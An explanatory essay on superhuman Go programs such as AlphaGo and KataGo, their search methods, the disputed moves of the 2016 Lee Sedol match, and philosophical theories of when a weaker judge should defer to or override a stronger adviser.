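# Superhuman Go play and the problem of judging advice one cannot follow

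## Go, its programs and three ways to treat advice

Go is a board game for two players that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Since 2016, computer programs have played it better than any human. Players now study with these programs but often cannot explain the moves the programs suggest. This makes Go a test case for the wider problem of how people should treat advice from an adviser more capable than they are at the task. An adviser can be superhuman, meaning reliably better than the best human at a task, and still make mistakes.

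### The game, its ranks and its handicaps

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, which in the full game has 19 lines each way. Stones never move once placed. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. The players stop and count when neither side can gain more. Under the rules most programs use, each side scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White also receives komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw.

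Go's rules are simple, but its positions are very hard to judge. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced the program AlphaGo. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences in Go and 10^124 in chess, too many for any computer to search to the end. Chess programs got round this by looking some moves ahead and then scoring the position with a formula based largely on a count of the remaining pieces. Go has no comparable formula. All stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive and on how it combines with stones on the far side of the board. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, point out that nobody can exactly measure "influence",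 the players' term for the effect of stones on the area around them. So a person who receives a recommended move cannot check it by looking at the resulting board, because the consequences may appear fifty moves later or in a line of play that never occurs.

Players start with kyu ranks, which count down as they improve, and then move to amateur dan ranks, which count up. On KGS, an online Go server, a player one dan rank above another wins about 79% of their games. Professional associations award separate ranks from 1 dan to 9 dan. The differences in strength between these ranks are much smaller than between amateur ranks. Professional ranks also reflect a player's career as well as present strength, so the best 9-dan professionals are clearly stronger than the weakest 9-dans.

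Handicap stones measure a difference in strength more directly. The weaker player places them on the board before the game starts, by custom one for each amateur rank of difference. The website *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* reports that KataGo, a free Go engine (a program that plays the game and evaluates positions), estimates each added stone at 12 to 15 points. Two stones are worth less than twice that, because Black moves first in an ordinary game anyway. A two-stone handicap therefore gives Black one extra move and removes the komi, which normally cancels a first-move advantage of 5 to 7 points. The sum fits the 18.5 points that The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports for a recent two-stone game. Between equal players of the highest class that is a crushing lead, and the engine estimated a 99% chance of winning for the player with the stones.

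### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, built AlphaGo from two neural networks and a search algorithm. A neural network uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output, and training changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples.

The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. Silver and his colleagues first trained it on 30 million positions from games on KGS to predict the move a strong human had made. It predicted the move correctly in 57% of positions outside its training set, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played against older versions of itself. Only the result of each game counted, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves of won games more probable and the moves of lost games less so. After this training, the copy won more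 than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. The team first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. The team then used 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself, which largely solved the problem. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's account for general readers, note that many had believed such an evaluation was impossible.

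Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. It runs many simulations, each following a path of possible moves from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that went through the move, and u is a bonus for moves worth exploring, proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. A natural-looking move with P = 0.40 and 99 visits has a bonus proportional to 0.004. An odd one with P = 0.02 and one visit has a bonus proportional to 0.01, so the search will try it again unless its results have been clearly worse.

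When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a much faster and cruder move-predictor plays the game out to the end, which gives a result z. AlphaGo combines them as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, and an even mixture, λ = 0.5, played best in DeepMind's tests. It then includes V in the average Q of every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

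This procedure can choose moves that human experts seldom play. Such a move starts with a low P and few visits, but if the simulations through it turn out well, its average rises and the search keeps returning to it until it overtakes the moves experts would have picked. The search produces visit counts, estimates and the line of play it visited most, but not the kind of reason a teacher would give. That line can help a little. In an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion, AlphaGo's search predicted one reply and Fan Hui played another; in his commentary afterwards, he preferred the predicted one.

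Go engines usually show their evaluation of a position as a win rate, which is their estimate of a player's chance of winning. AlphaGo's value network was trained on games in which a program played both sides, so it estimates the chance of winning if both sides play strongly for the rest of the game. The displayed win rate therefore does not apply to a person who follows the engine for one move and then plays on alone.

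### Winning by half a point

Because only the result counted in training, AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. If one move wins by half a point in 95 cases out of 100 and another wins by twenty points in 85, AlphaGo plays the first, although most onlookers would admire the second. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, by half a point. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that the program always takes the path to victory it rates as surest.

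Programs could be rewarded for points instead of for winning, but they would play worse. Morandin, Amato and colleagues explain in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* that the search averages over many outcomes, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a high chance of winning by half a point. Engines of AlphaGo's type are rewarded only for the result, so they give points away when they are ahead. Some of these slack moves make the win safer. Others have no benefit, because late in a won game several moves all win with near certainty, and nothing in the program's objective favours the one that keeps the most points. Both kinds look like errors to a spectator who counts territory, who therefore can't tell them from real errors.

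### What came after

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in a piece of the same name (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). AlphaGo Zero merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. It started from random play and learned entirely from games against itself, using no human games. It then won all 100 games of a match against the version that had beaten Lee.

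DeepMind never released these programs to the public, so most players met superhuman Go through free engines that copied the method. Volunteers lent their computers to train Leela Zero over millions of games. KataGo followed in 2019. Its network also learns to predict the final score and which side will own each point of the board, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes. A player can therefore see where the engine predicts gains, which a win rate alone doesn't show. KataGo also plays for a higher score as a secondary aim, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, and this should make needlessly slack moves rarer.

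KataGo is still getting stronger. Its volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games, and in August 2026 the project moved to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its lead over humans is harder to establish because its published ratings come only from games between its own networks, which the project warns may inflate them somewhat. The evidence from games against people is limited and mixed. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro* reports that professionals had lost unofficial games to it even with a four-stone handicap, yet Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it in July 2026 with two stones. These results suggest a gap of about two stones for the very top players and more for almost everyone else.

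Programs this strong can still make elementary mistakes. An early version of Facebook's engine ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, but Facebook AI (2019) found that the system never fully mastered ladders, long diagonal chases across the board that beginners learn to read.

### When appearance misleads

Put such an engine in the position of an adviser. It recommends a move, and the move is either better or worse than the one the player would have made by himself. The move also looks either right or wrong to him. If he simply goes by looks, there are four possible outcomes:

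| | The advice looks right to him | The advice looks wrong to him |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | He follows it and gains | He rejects it and forgoes the gain |
| **The advice is wrong** | He follows it and bears the loss | He rejects it and avoids the loss |

When a suggested move looks as good or bad to the player as it really is, he needs no theory of advice. He may gain a great deal from the suggestion, since people often recognise a good move that they would never have found. The difficulty arises when a good move looks bad to him or a bad move looks good.

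Good advice that looks wrong is common in Go. Baker and Fan describe a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones in a row on the second line from the edge. According to a Go saying, the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. The six stones secured only four points, and most players would have dismissed the idea. AlphaGo won because the stones kept White's groups apart and White's influence slowly wore away. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which some experts first took for a mistake, is the best-known example. Such moves are surprising recommendations, meaning advice that the person advised would not have chosen and cannot at first explain. A player who rejects all such advice loses much of the benefit of having a stronger adviser.

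A player may accept bad advice because the move appeals to human habits, or may accept an odd-looking move because of the adviser's reputation. The second mistake is more tempting when the adviser is stronger.

Whether a player gains by following advice that looks wrong to him depends on how harmful the errors are as well as how frequent they are. Suppose 100 recommendations look wrong to him, but 90 would each raise his chance of winning by 2 percentage points over his own move, and the other ten would each lower it by 10. Following them all would gain him 180 points and lose him 100, for a net gain of 80. If he could pick out the ten bad ones, he would keep the whole 180. But if each bad one lowered his chance by 20 points, he would do worse by following them all than by ignoring them all, even though the adviser would still be right nine times in ten.

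During the 2016 match Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that the player should not even try to pick out the bad moves. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares a human who claims to see AlphaGo's mistakes to someone who claims to see exploitable patterns in share prices with the naked eye. If you think X is best and AlphaGo plays Y, he argued, the sensible conclusion is that you have misjudged X or Y. This argument requires only that humans cannot tell where AlphaGo's play falls short, not that its play is perfect. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game with moves that looked bad and were bad. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now described AlphaGo's play as mostly "stupid" moves that were too clever for humans to understand, plus a few that really were stupid. He kept the argument for chess,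 where programs had been far ahead of humans for years. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on both the adviser's errors and the weaker judge's ability to see any sign of them.

Advice can be hard to judge even when the adviser is honest. AlphaGo did not deceive the professionals who watched it, though its narrow leads hid its strength from them. As Yudkowsky noted, the program probably had no model of human opponents and played as if against a copy of itself.

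### Deference, override and learning

A person who receives a surprising recommendation can defer to it, acting on the advice whether or not he sees the reasons for it. He can also override it and act on his own judgement. Someone who follows an adviser because he has checked its record is still deferring, since the record doesn't show why this particular move is good. A player who overrides an engine may have a sound reason, such as noticing a ladder or something else that the engine handles badly.

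Learning means studying an adviser's choices until one's own unaided judgement improves. It helps with later decisions, so a player who intends to learn must still defer to or override the advice on the current move. He may defer now and study the move that evening. Tournament rules forbid engines, so during those games he can rely only on what he has learned.

Learning is also easy to confuse with copying. Baker and Fan mention that Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, used an AlphaGo variation in a tournament game and won. The game alone doesn't show whether he had understood the variation or memorised it, and a player who repeats a memorised move is still deferring to the engine. If he plays better than before in positions where he has no engine move to remember, he has learned, and some recommendations that used to look wrong to him will now look right.

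## The 2016 match: a good move and real errors that looked alike

The professionals who watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol were in much the same position as someone receiving advice. They saw each move without the reasons for it and had to judge within minutes whether it was good. The five games took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours per game plus three 60-second overtime periods, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a page the company updated after every game.

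DeepMind's English broadcast had two commentators: Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, and Chris Garlock, a 3-dan amateur who edited the American Go E-Journal. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records that Kim Myungwan, another 9-dan professional, commented on a second channel. Professionals had studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui from five months earlier and gave it only a 5 to 10% chance of beating Lee in each game, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. That expectation probably affected how they read odd moves, since a viewer who thinks a player is weak will take an odd move for a blunder. By the fourth game AlphaGo had won three times, so the same viewer had reason to look for a plan behind such a move.

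### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2, on 10 March. Nearly an hour into the game, it turned away from a group in the lower half of the board and played on the right side, diagonally next to a single white stone and one line farther from the edge. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone down, giving the defender territory along the edge and the attacker influence towards the centre. Players usually use it against a stone on the third line, but Lee's stone was on the fourth, so AlphaGo's was on the fifth. Players were taught that this was a bad trade, because a defender who extends along the fourth line gains an extra row of territory, and the attacker's influence does not make up for it.

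In a post after the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from AlphaGo's own data and measures how unusual the move was among humans, not how good it was.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer the move, according to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, or nearly 15 according to other accounts. Either way, he spent at least a tenth of his two hours on one reply. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, he said he had thought of the program as a calculator of probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

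The best-known reaction to the move is "I thought it was a mistake", which many pages attribute to Redmond. One of them, *Move 37*, is unreliable because it also places the stone on the exact centre of the board. According to a reporter in Seoul, one commentator, described as a very talented player himself, called the move very surprising. The other then chuckled and said that he had thought it was a mistake. The description fits Redmond much better than Garlock, who is an amateur, so the famous line is probably Garlock's. Redmond was puzzled too. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently because he assumed that someone had relayed the move wrongly.

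This makes the evidence that professionals judged the move a mistake weaker than the legend suggests, though there is good evidence that they could not explain it. Redmond at first doubted that AlphaGo had played the move at all, which is different from studying it and finding it bad. The harshest reaction is hearsay. In the forum discussion *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a player had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, and he asked whether it was this one.

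By his own account, Fan Hui first found the move odd, then after about ten seconds saw how it worked together with the 18 black stones already on the board. He came to call it beautiful and unlike anything a human would play. But he had spent the previous five months advising DeepMind and playing against AlphaGo, and he told the story after AlphaGo had won. His account is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a professional without that experience would recognise such a move as good.

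The people who built AlphaGo had no better explanation. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of them as saying that the team had no idea what moves the program would come up with. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Hassabis, at the press conference after game 2, called some of the moves surprising and beautiful "according to the commentators". He also said that the team had not felt very confident late in the game, because the professionals kept changing their minds about who was ahead. In this game, AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances, which rose through the second half, was a better guide than the experts' judgment.

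### Whether Move 37 decided the game

Move 37 has become a standard example of machine insight. Google DeepMind calls it pivotal on its AlphaGo page. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) wrote that AlphaGo had demonstrated the potential of AI with this single creative play. Soha's Vietnamese article *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu* relays his account that the move turned the game, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun also reported that the supposed mistake had decided the game.

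Later engines also rate the move as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) is a published analysis by KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. But KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over Move 37 and the few moves around it, so it doesn't support the idea that the move swung the game. Black had other moves that were about equally good, and Lee's answer was sound.

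Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25%, which is 2,500 times AlphaGo's estimate for a human player. KataGo's network learned from games it played against itself, so the difference mostly reflects human habit. The professionals had difficulty judging whether the resulting shapes would be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later. They did not miss a long tactical sequence, since the likely continuations were fairly plain.

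The shoulder hit's contribution to the final position doesn't show how much it gained over the alternatives, since another sound move at that point would have gained something elsewhere. A defender of Hassabis's claim could still point to that contribution. *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a Go programmer's comment from the same day, notes that the shoulder hit made an earlier odd-looking move work and that Black ended with ten points of territory in that area. Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned.

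Professionals at the time looked elsewhere for the cause of Lee's defeat. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan, blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime. Kim Myungwan was still saying around move 150 that Lee had made almost no mistakes, according to the forum discussion of the game. Professionals also disagreed about a later fight on the lower side. One viewer of *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), Redmond's video review of the game, recalled that the Japanese professional Takao Shinji had thought the fight went clearly Lee's way. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the University of Toronto that it is generally quite difficult to tell which moves in Go are decisive.

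Move 37 may still have hurt Lee by using up his time. He spent 12 to 15 minutes on his answer, later ran out of regular time, and made his mistakes in overtime, if Yoo is right. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. It also has little to do with the move's insight, because an equally surprising bad move could have taken him just as long to answer.

### Move 78 and the collapse in game 4

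Lee had already lost the match before game 4 on 13 March. Playing White, he took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, which he would have to break into. Redmond told Garlock (2016) in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Lee had tried this since game 2 without success. By the middle of the game, the strategy seemed to be failing again. Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo* puts AlphaGo's lead at about ten points.

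With move 78 Lee wedged a stone between two black stones near the centre. AlphaGo had again estimated the chance of anyone playing there at 1 in 10,000, so its search had probably barely explored the move. It replied mistakenly after about a minute, its usual time.

AlphaGo's evaluation showed no sign of trouble for eight moves. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that Hassabis tweeted during the game that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87. Until then, anyone who relied on that number would have believed that Black was comfortably ahead. The number had been more reliable than the commentators in game 2, but here it was misleading when a warning would have been most useful.

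Players soon argued about the cause. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion begun by apetresc (2016), one participant suggested that AlphaGo normally carried over analysis from earlier turns and had almost none to carry over for a move it did not expect. Another replied that the evaluation stayed high for eight more moves, so a little more thinking time at move 79 would hardly have helped. In a statement after the game, printed by beSUCCESS, DeepMind conceded that it was hard to say when and where AlphaGo would show "holes in its knowledge", or to find them through internal tests alone.

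Commentators praised the wedge at once. Redmond called it really brilliant and said it had enabled Lee to win, and Gu Li reportedly called it divine. But Kim Myungwan and his fellow commentator Haylee could not make it work if Black answered correctly. Redmond reviewed the game with DeepMind's researchers that night and again at breakfast, and they were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake. By the next day he had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that the move did not work.

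The better answer was one point away from AlphaGo's move 79. Solomon, a 5-dan amateur, argued in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that Black should have played at L10 (the letter gives the column and the number the row) instead of K10, and that Lee would then have come out worse. L10 wasn't easy to find. An Younggil, a professional, said he had not seen it while watching the game, and Solomon linked to video reviews in which Gu Li and Ke Jie discussed the wedge without going over that reply. A professional who had to approve or reject move 79 on the spot might well have approved it.

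Analysis with stronger engines also supports the sceptics. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the wedge. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* describes an amateur's more detailed test. Before the wedge, Leela Zero gave Black more than an 80% chance of winning. In about five million simulations searching for White's best move, it never considered the wedge. The amateur then placed the wedge on the board and had two copies of the engine continue the game. Black played the same moves as AlphaGo until move 83, where it chose a different one, and White did not win.

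If that result holds, AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was not yet fatal, and AlphaGo could still have won four moves later. The test followed a single line of play with a small network, so it is weak evidence about exactly where AlphaGo lost. But it is consistent with KataGo's evaluation and Redmond's judgment that the wedge did not win by force.

Lee may still have chosen well. He was behind, and quiet, accurate play would probably have lost slowly. A complicated move that demands an exact answer gives the opponent a chance to go wrong. Solomon first described the wedge as a kind of bluff, then withdrew the word and called it the best move Lee had. Janjevic (2016) reports in *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* that Lee said after the game he had found weaknesses in the program. So a move that fails against the best reply can still be a good choice against an opponent who may not find that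 reply.

After its evaluation fell, AlphaGo played several strange moves that lost points, including those that made Yudkowsky withdraw part of his case for trusting the program. The British Go Association's report describes them as "seemingly to test Lee", which implies a purpose. A more mundane explanation is that only the result counts for AlphaGo, so in a lost game it risks nothing by trying a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it. Lee answered accurately, although he was in overtime, and AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

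### The doubtful exchange in game 5

Lee asked to play Black in game 5, on 15 March. AlphaGo won. Google's report that day mentioned a move in an early fight that looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new one. Redmond pointed to move 48 and compared it with the mistake in game 4. The British Go Association called the move a clear error and quoted Redmond's estimate that it lost about five points, which was not fatal.

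Six months later, DeepMind published *Game 5*, a detailed commentary by Fan Hui (2016) with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Fan places the doubtful choice ten moves later in the same fight, at move 58. Move 48 was a cut that made the fight severe, and by move 57 many live commentators had found a continuation that would have given Lee serious trouble. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Lee answered with 59, and AlphaGo's group of stones died.

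Fan Hui checked AlphaGo's data and found that its win rate had barely changed. He grants that the choice was foolish for anyone looking for the best move, and that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. But he argues that the dead stones let White make gains on the lower side with move 60, which would have failed earlier. AlphaGo's win rate was 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68 and 92% at move 144.

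The steady win rate is weak support for this defence, because it would also stay steady if the program had lost a lot and failed to detect it. In game 4 the win rate had held up just after a real mistake. Redmond's estimate is more useful because it comes from outside the program. If AlphaGo lost about five points in the exchange, it made a real error, though not one large enough to lose the game. The game was still open at that stage, so AlphaGo was not just giving up points it didn't need for a certain win.

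The apparent gift may even have harmed Lee. Fan Hui thinks it gave Lee a false sense of superiority, so he made his stones safe at move 79 when he would normally have pushed out into the centre. If this guess about Lee's state of mind is right, Lee correctly saw that AlphaGo had lost the local fight but overestimated what that meant for the whole board.

The objections to AlphaGo's moves also differed in kind. Critics of Move 37 relied on a general rule about which lines are worth playing on, and the rule was wrong in that position. Critics of the moves in games 4 and 5 could name a better move and show what would follow, and their objections have held up better. This fits what players have seen since, with engines far better than humans at broad judgement but top professionals still occasionally able to out-calculate them in sharp fights. But three cases are too few to establish a rule,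 and An Younggil's experience shows that even a professional may not find the refutation in time.

### What one match can show

Much of what people repeat about these moves dates from after the games, when everyone knew who had won. Fan Hui described his ten seconds only after AlphaGo had won, and his defence of the exchange in game 5 appeared in September. Hindsight makes it easy to find reasons why a game had to end as it did, but those reasons may be wrong. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay from the week of the match, says that chess programs have found many errors in the commentaries on classic games.

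The results also affected how people judged the moves. After AlphaGo won game 2, a move that hardly changed the evaluation came to be seen as the turning point. Lee's wedge in game 4, which he won, became known as "God's Touch" even though it fails against the best reply. If Lee had won game 2, writers might well have blamed the same fifth-line stone for AlphaGo's defeat, and KataGo's evaluation of it would be no different. Courtesy may also have influenced the verdicts. One forum participant noticed that Hassabis first tweeted about a mistake at move 79 and then, at the press conference, stressed the brilliance of Lee's wedge. Google DeepMind's page now describes the two famous moves as equally unlikely and equally inventive, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 supports only the claim that they were equally unlikely.

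People tend to remember the winner's surprising moves and forget the slightly weak ones. Games 3, 4 and 5 lasted 176, 180 and 280 moves, so AlphaGo played more than 300 moves in those three games, but the debate concerns only a handful. Even in game 2, Move 37 was not the only surprise. Kierulf lists move 13, where professionals would have extended on the lower side first, and move 15, which they usually play much later. Viewers of Redmond's review recalled Kim Myungwan saying of yet another move that if it was good, the program was stronger than he was.

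The match therefore shows that a program strong enough to beat Lee could play both a sound move that baffled professionals and a bad one that some of them failed to catch. A player can't learn from it how often odd-looking advice is right or how much harm the bad advice does. To estimate both, someone would have to list every move that professionals doubted while the game was still undecided, including the forgotten ones, and use a stronger engine to compare each with the move the professionals preferred.

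## Theory: when a weaker judge can tell good advice from bad

### The arithmetic of override

Someone who rejects part of a stronger adviser's surprising advice avoids some errors and loses some good choices. Whether he gains overall depends on five quantities. Let q be the share of surprising recommendations that are wrong, c the share of the wrong ones that he rejects, and f the share of the right ones that he rejects by mistake. L is the average loss from following a wrong recommendation and G the average gain from following a right one, both compared with the choice he would have made himself. Overriding beats following everything when

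q × c × L > (1 − q) × f × G

Suppose that 5 of 100 surprising recommendations are wrong, and that a weaker judge rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. The judge avoids 3 errors and loses 28.5 good choices, so the rejections help only if the average harm from a wrong recommendation is more than 9.5 times the average benefit from a right one. The table shows how this threshold changes with the adviser's error rate.

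| Wrong recommendations out of 100 | Errors avoided | Good choices lost | How many times the average gain an error must cost | Share of his rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 2% |
| 5 | 3 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | 2 | 33% |

This person judges better than chance, since he is twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Yet when only 5 in 100 recommendations are wrong, about nine in ten of those he rejects are right. If the adviser improves and he does not, overriding the adviser becomes harder to justify.

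He could also reject all surprising advice. If 5 pieces in 100 are wrong, picking and choosing is his best policy only when an error loses between 9.5 and about 33 times what a good choice gains. He should follow everything if an error loses less than that, and reject everything if it loses more, because the 2 errors he would still let through by picking and choosing would then outweigh the 66.5 good choices he would keep. If he rejected right and wrong advice at the same rate, picking and choosing would never be the best policy.

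Surprise by itself is weak evidence of an error. Suppose an engine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and that half of the wrong ones surprise the player but only a fifth of the right ones do. That makes 10 surprising errors and 196 surprising good moves, so his surprise raises the chance of an error from 2% to only about 5%. A stronger adviser finds more good moves that he would never have considered, so his surprise is even weaker evidence. AlphaGo estimated that Move 37 and Lee Sedol's wedge were equally surprising, but only the wedge had a refutation.

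The calculation changes when one error can do far more damage than the rest. Suppose four of the five wrong recommendations each lose as much as a good one gains, and the fifth loses 200 times as much. Overriding can still leave him worse off, even though the average error now loses about 41 times the average gain. If the three errors he catches are all small, he saves 3 units, loses 28.5 and still suffers the 200-unit loss. The result depends on how often he catches the most damaging errors, which a catch rate averaged over all errors doesn't show.

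He may find it easier to spot recommendations that could cause an irreversible loss than to spot wrong ones. If only ten of the 100 carry that risk, he can reject all ten, lose at most nine good choices and be sure to avoid the disaster. Such caution is more valuable when the choice is repeated. If each recommendation carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, an adviser will have ruined about 10% of its followers after 100 recommendations and half of them after 700, and those followers miss all later gains. A Go player doesn't face this problem, because a loss in one game doesn't carry over to the next.

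### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

To reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice, a judge needs evidence beyond how the advice looks to him. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of people qualified to rate experts, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

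Unlike Goldman's novice, who has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to use, a professional Go player has many, and they can mislead him about a stronger adviser. If he rates an engine by how often it agrees with him, he marks it down for the moves where it is better than he is.

Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, from exoteric ones, whose truth he can. Experts' arguments rest largely on esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom confirm a conclusion by following the argument. He can still observe how the experts handle objections. If one answers them all and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are poor evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

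The line of play a Go engine predicts is the closest it comes to giving an argument for a move. A player can see which stones the line captures, but he can't judge the value of the final position when it depends on influence. He learns more by trying his own replies. If the engine has a good answer to each of them, its analysis probably goes deeper than his, even if he can't evaluate the final position.

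The weight of an expert's endorsement depends on how much more likely the expert is to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an engine endorses a move 90% of the time if the move is best and 30% of the time if it is not. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds that the move is best by 3. If a second engine with the same rates and independent errors also endorses the move, the two endorsements together multiply the odds by 9. A copy of the first engine would add nothing, because it agrees whether the first is right or wrong. If the second engine agreed with the first 95% of the time when the first was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong, the two endorsements would together multiply the odds by only about 3.6. Engines that learned from self-play by similar methods may well be closer to this last case than to independence.

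In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that dependent opinions can add weight and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Someone who chose carefully whom to follow may supply some evidence that the leader is reliable. Goldman himself accepts that a second expert adds evidence if she hears the first one's reasons, looks for objections and can answer them. So a professional who adopts an engine's move after trying to refute it gives other players more reason to trust the move than a second copy of the engine would.

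**Appraisals** include ranks, ratings and the opinions of leading players. They measure general strength, but a player deciding about one move needs to know how well the engine plays positions of that type. ELF OpenGo, for example, won all its games against top professionals but still misread ladders.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A Go engine has no financial interest in its advice, but its objective can differ from the player's. AlphaGo, for example, didn't try to win by a larger margin. A player who knows about such a difference can allow for it. A bias that all the experts share is harder to detect, because asking another expert doesn't reveal it.

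Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, although judging it seems to require the expertise the novice lacks. He answers that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can check it) at one time and exoteric (novices can check it too) later. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Go offers the same kind of check within hours, because a beginner can learn to count the final score.

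That score, however, reflects a hundred or more choices at once. A long run of wins is good evidence that the adviser's errors are rare or small, which helps with q and L in the override condition. It doesn't show which of today's recommendations is bad, so it does little to raise c or lower f.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose an engine's track record has convinced a player that it is far better than he is, but he still sees reasons against its latest move. Philosophers disagree about how he should treat those reasons. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that a legitimate political authority gives people directives that replace their own reasons for acting. The authority helps them act on the right reasons more reliably than they would alone, and they lose this benefit if they reconsider each directive for themselves.

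Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority*. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) describes her Preemption Thesis, under which a rational person who learns that an epistemic authority believes something adopts the belief. They also replace all their previous reasons bearing on the question with the fact that the authority believes it. The article argues that this thesis has problematic results. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey regards experts as advisers, whose testimony people should weigh with the rest of their evidence.

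These views often recommend the same action. Suppose a player is choosing between two moves and the engine is right 95% of the time, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of its move. The player has a reason for the other move, and such reasons have been right 70% of the time, or 7 to 3. If his errors and the engine's are independent, he should divide 19 by 7/3, which leaves odds of about 8 to 1 for the engine. His confidence in its move falls from 95% to 89%, but he should still play it. If such reasons were right 98% of the time, the odds would favour his own move by about 2.6 to 1. The views would then disagree, because a player who weighs his reason against the engine's advice would override the engine, while one who has replaced his reasons with that advice would still follow it.

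The calculation depends on the player's reason being new information, which it usually isn't. He may object that a move gives up territory, but the engine's evaluation already reflects that loss, so subtracting it again would count it twice. This is the best argument for letting the engine's advice replace one's own reasons. But if the engine has misread a ladder, the player's correct reading is new information, because the engine's evaluation doesn't reflect it.

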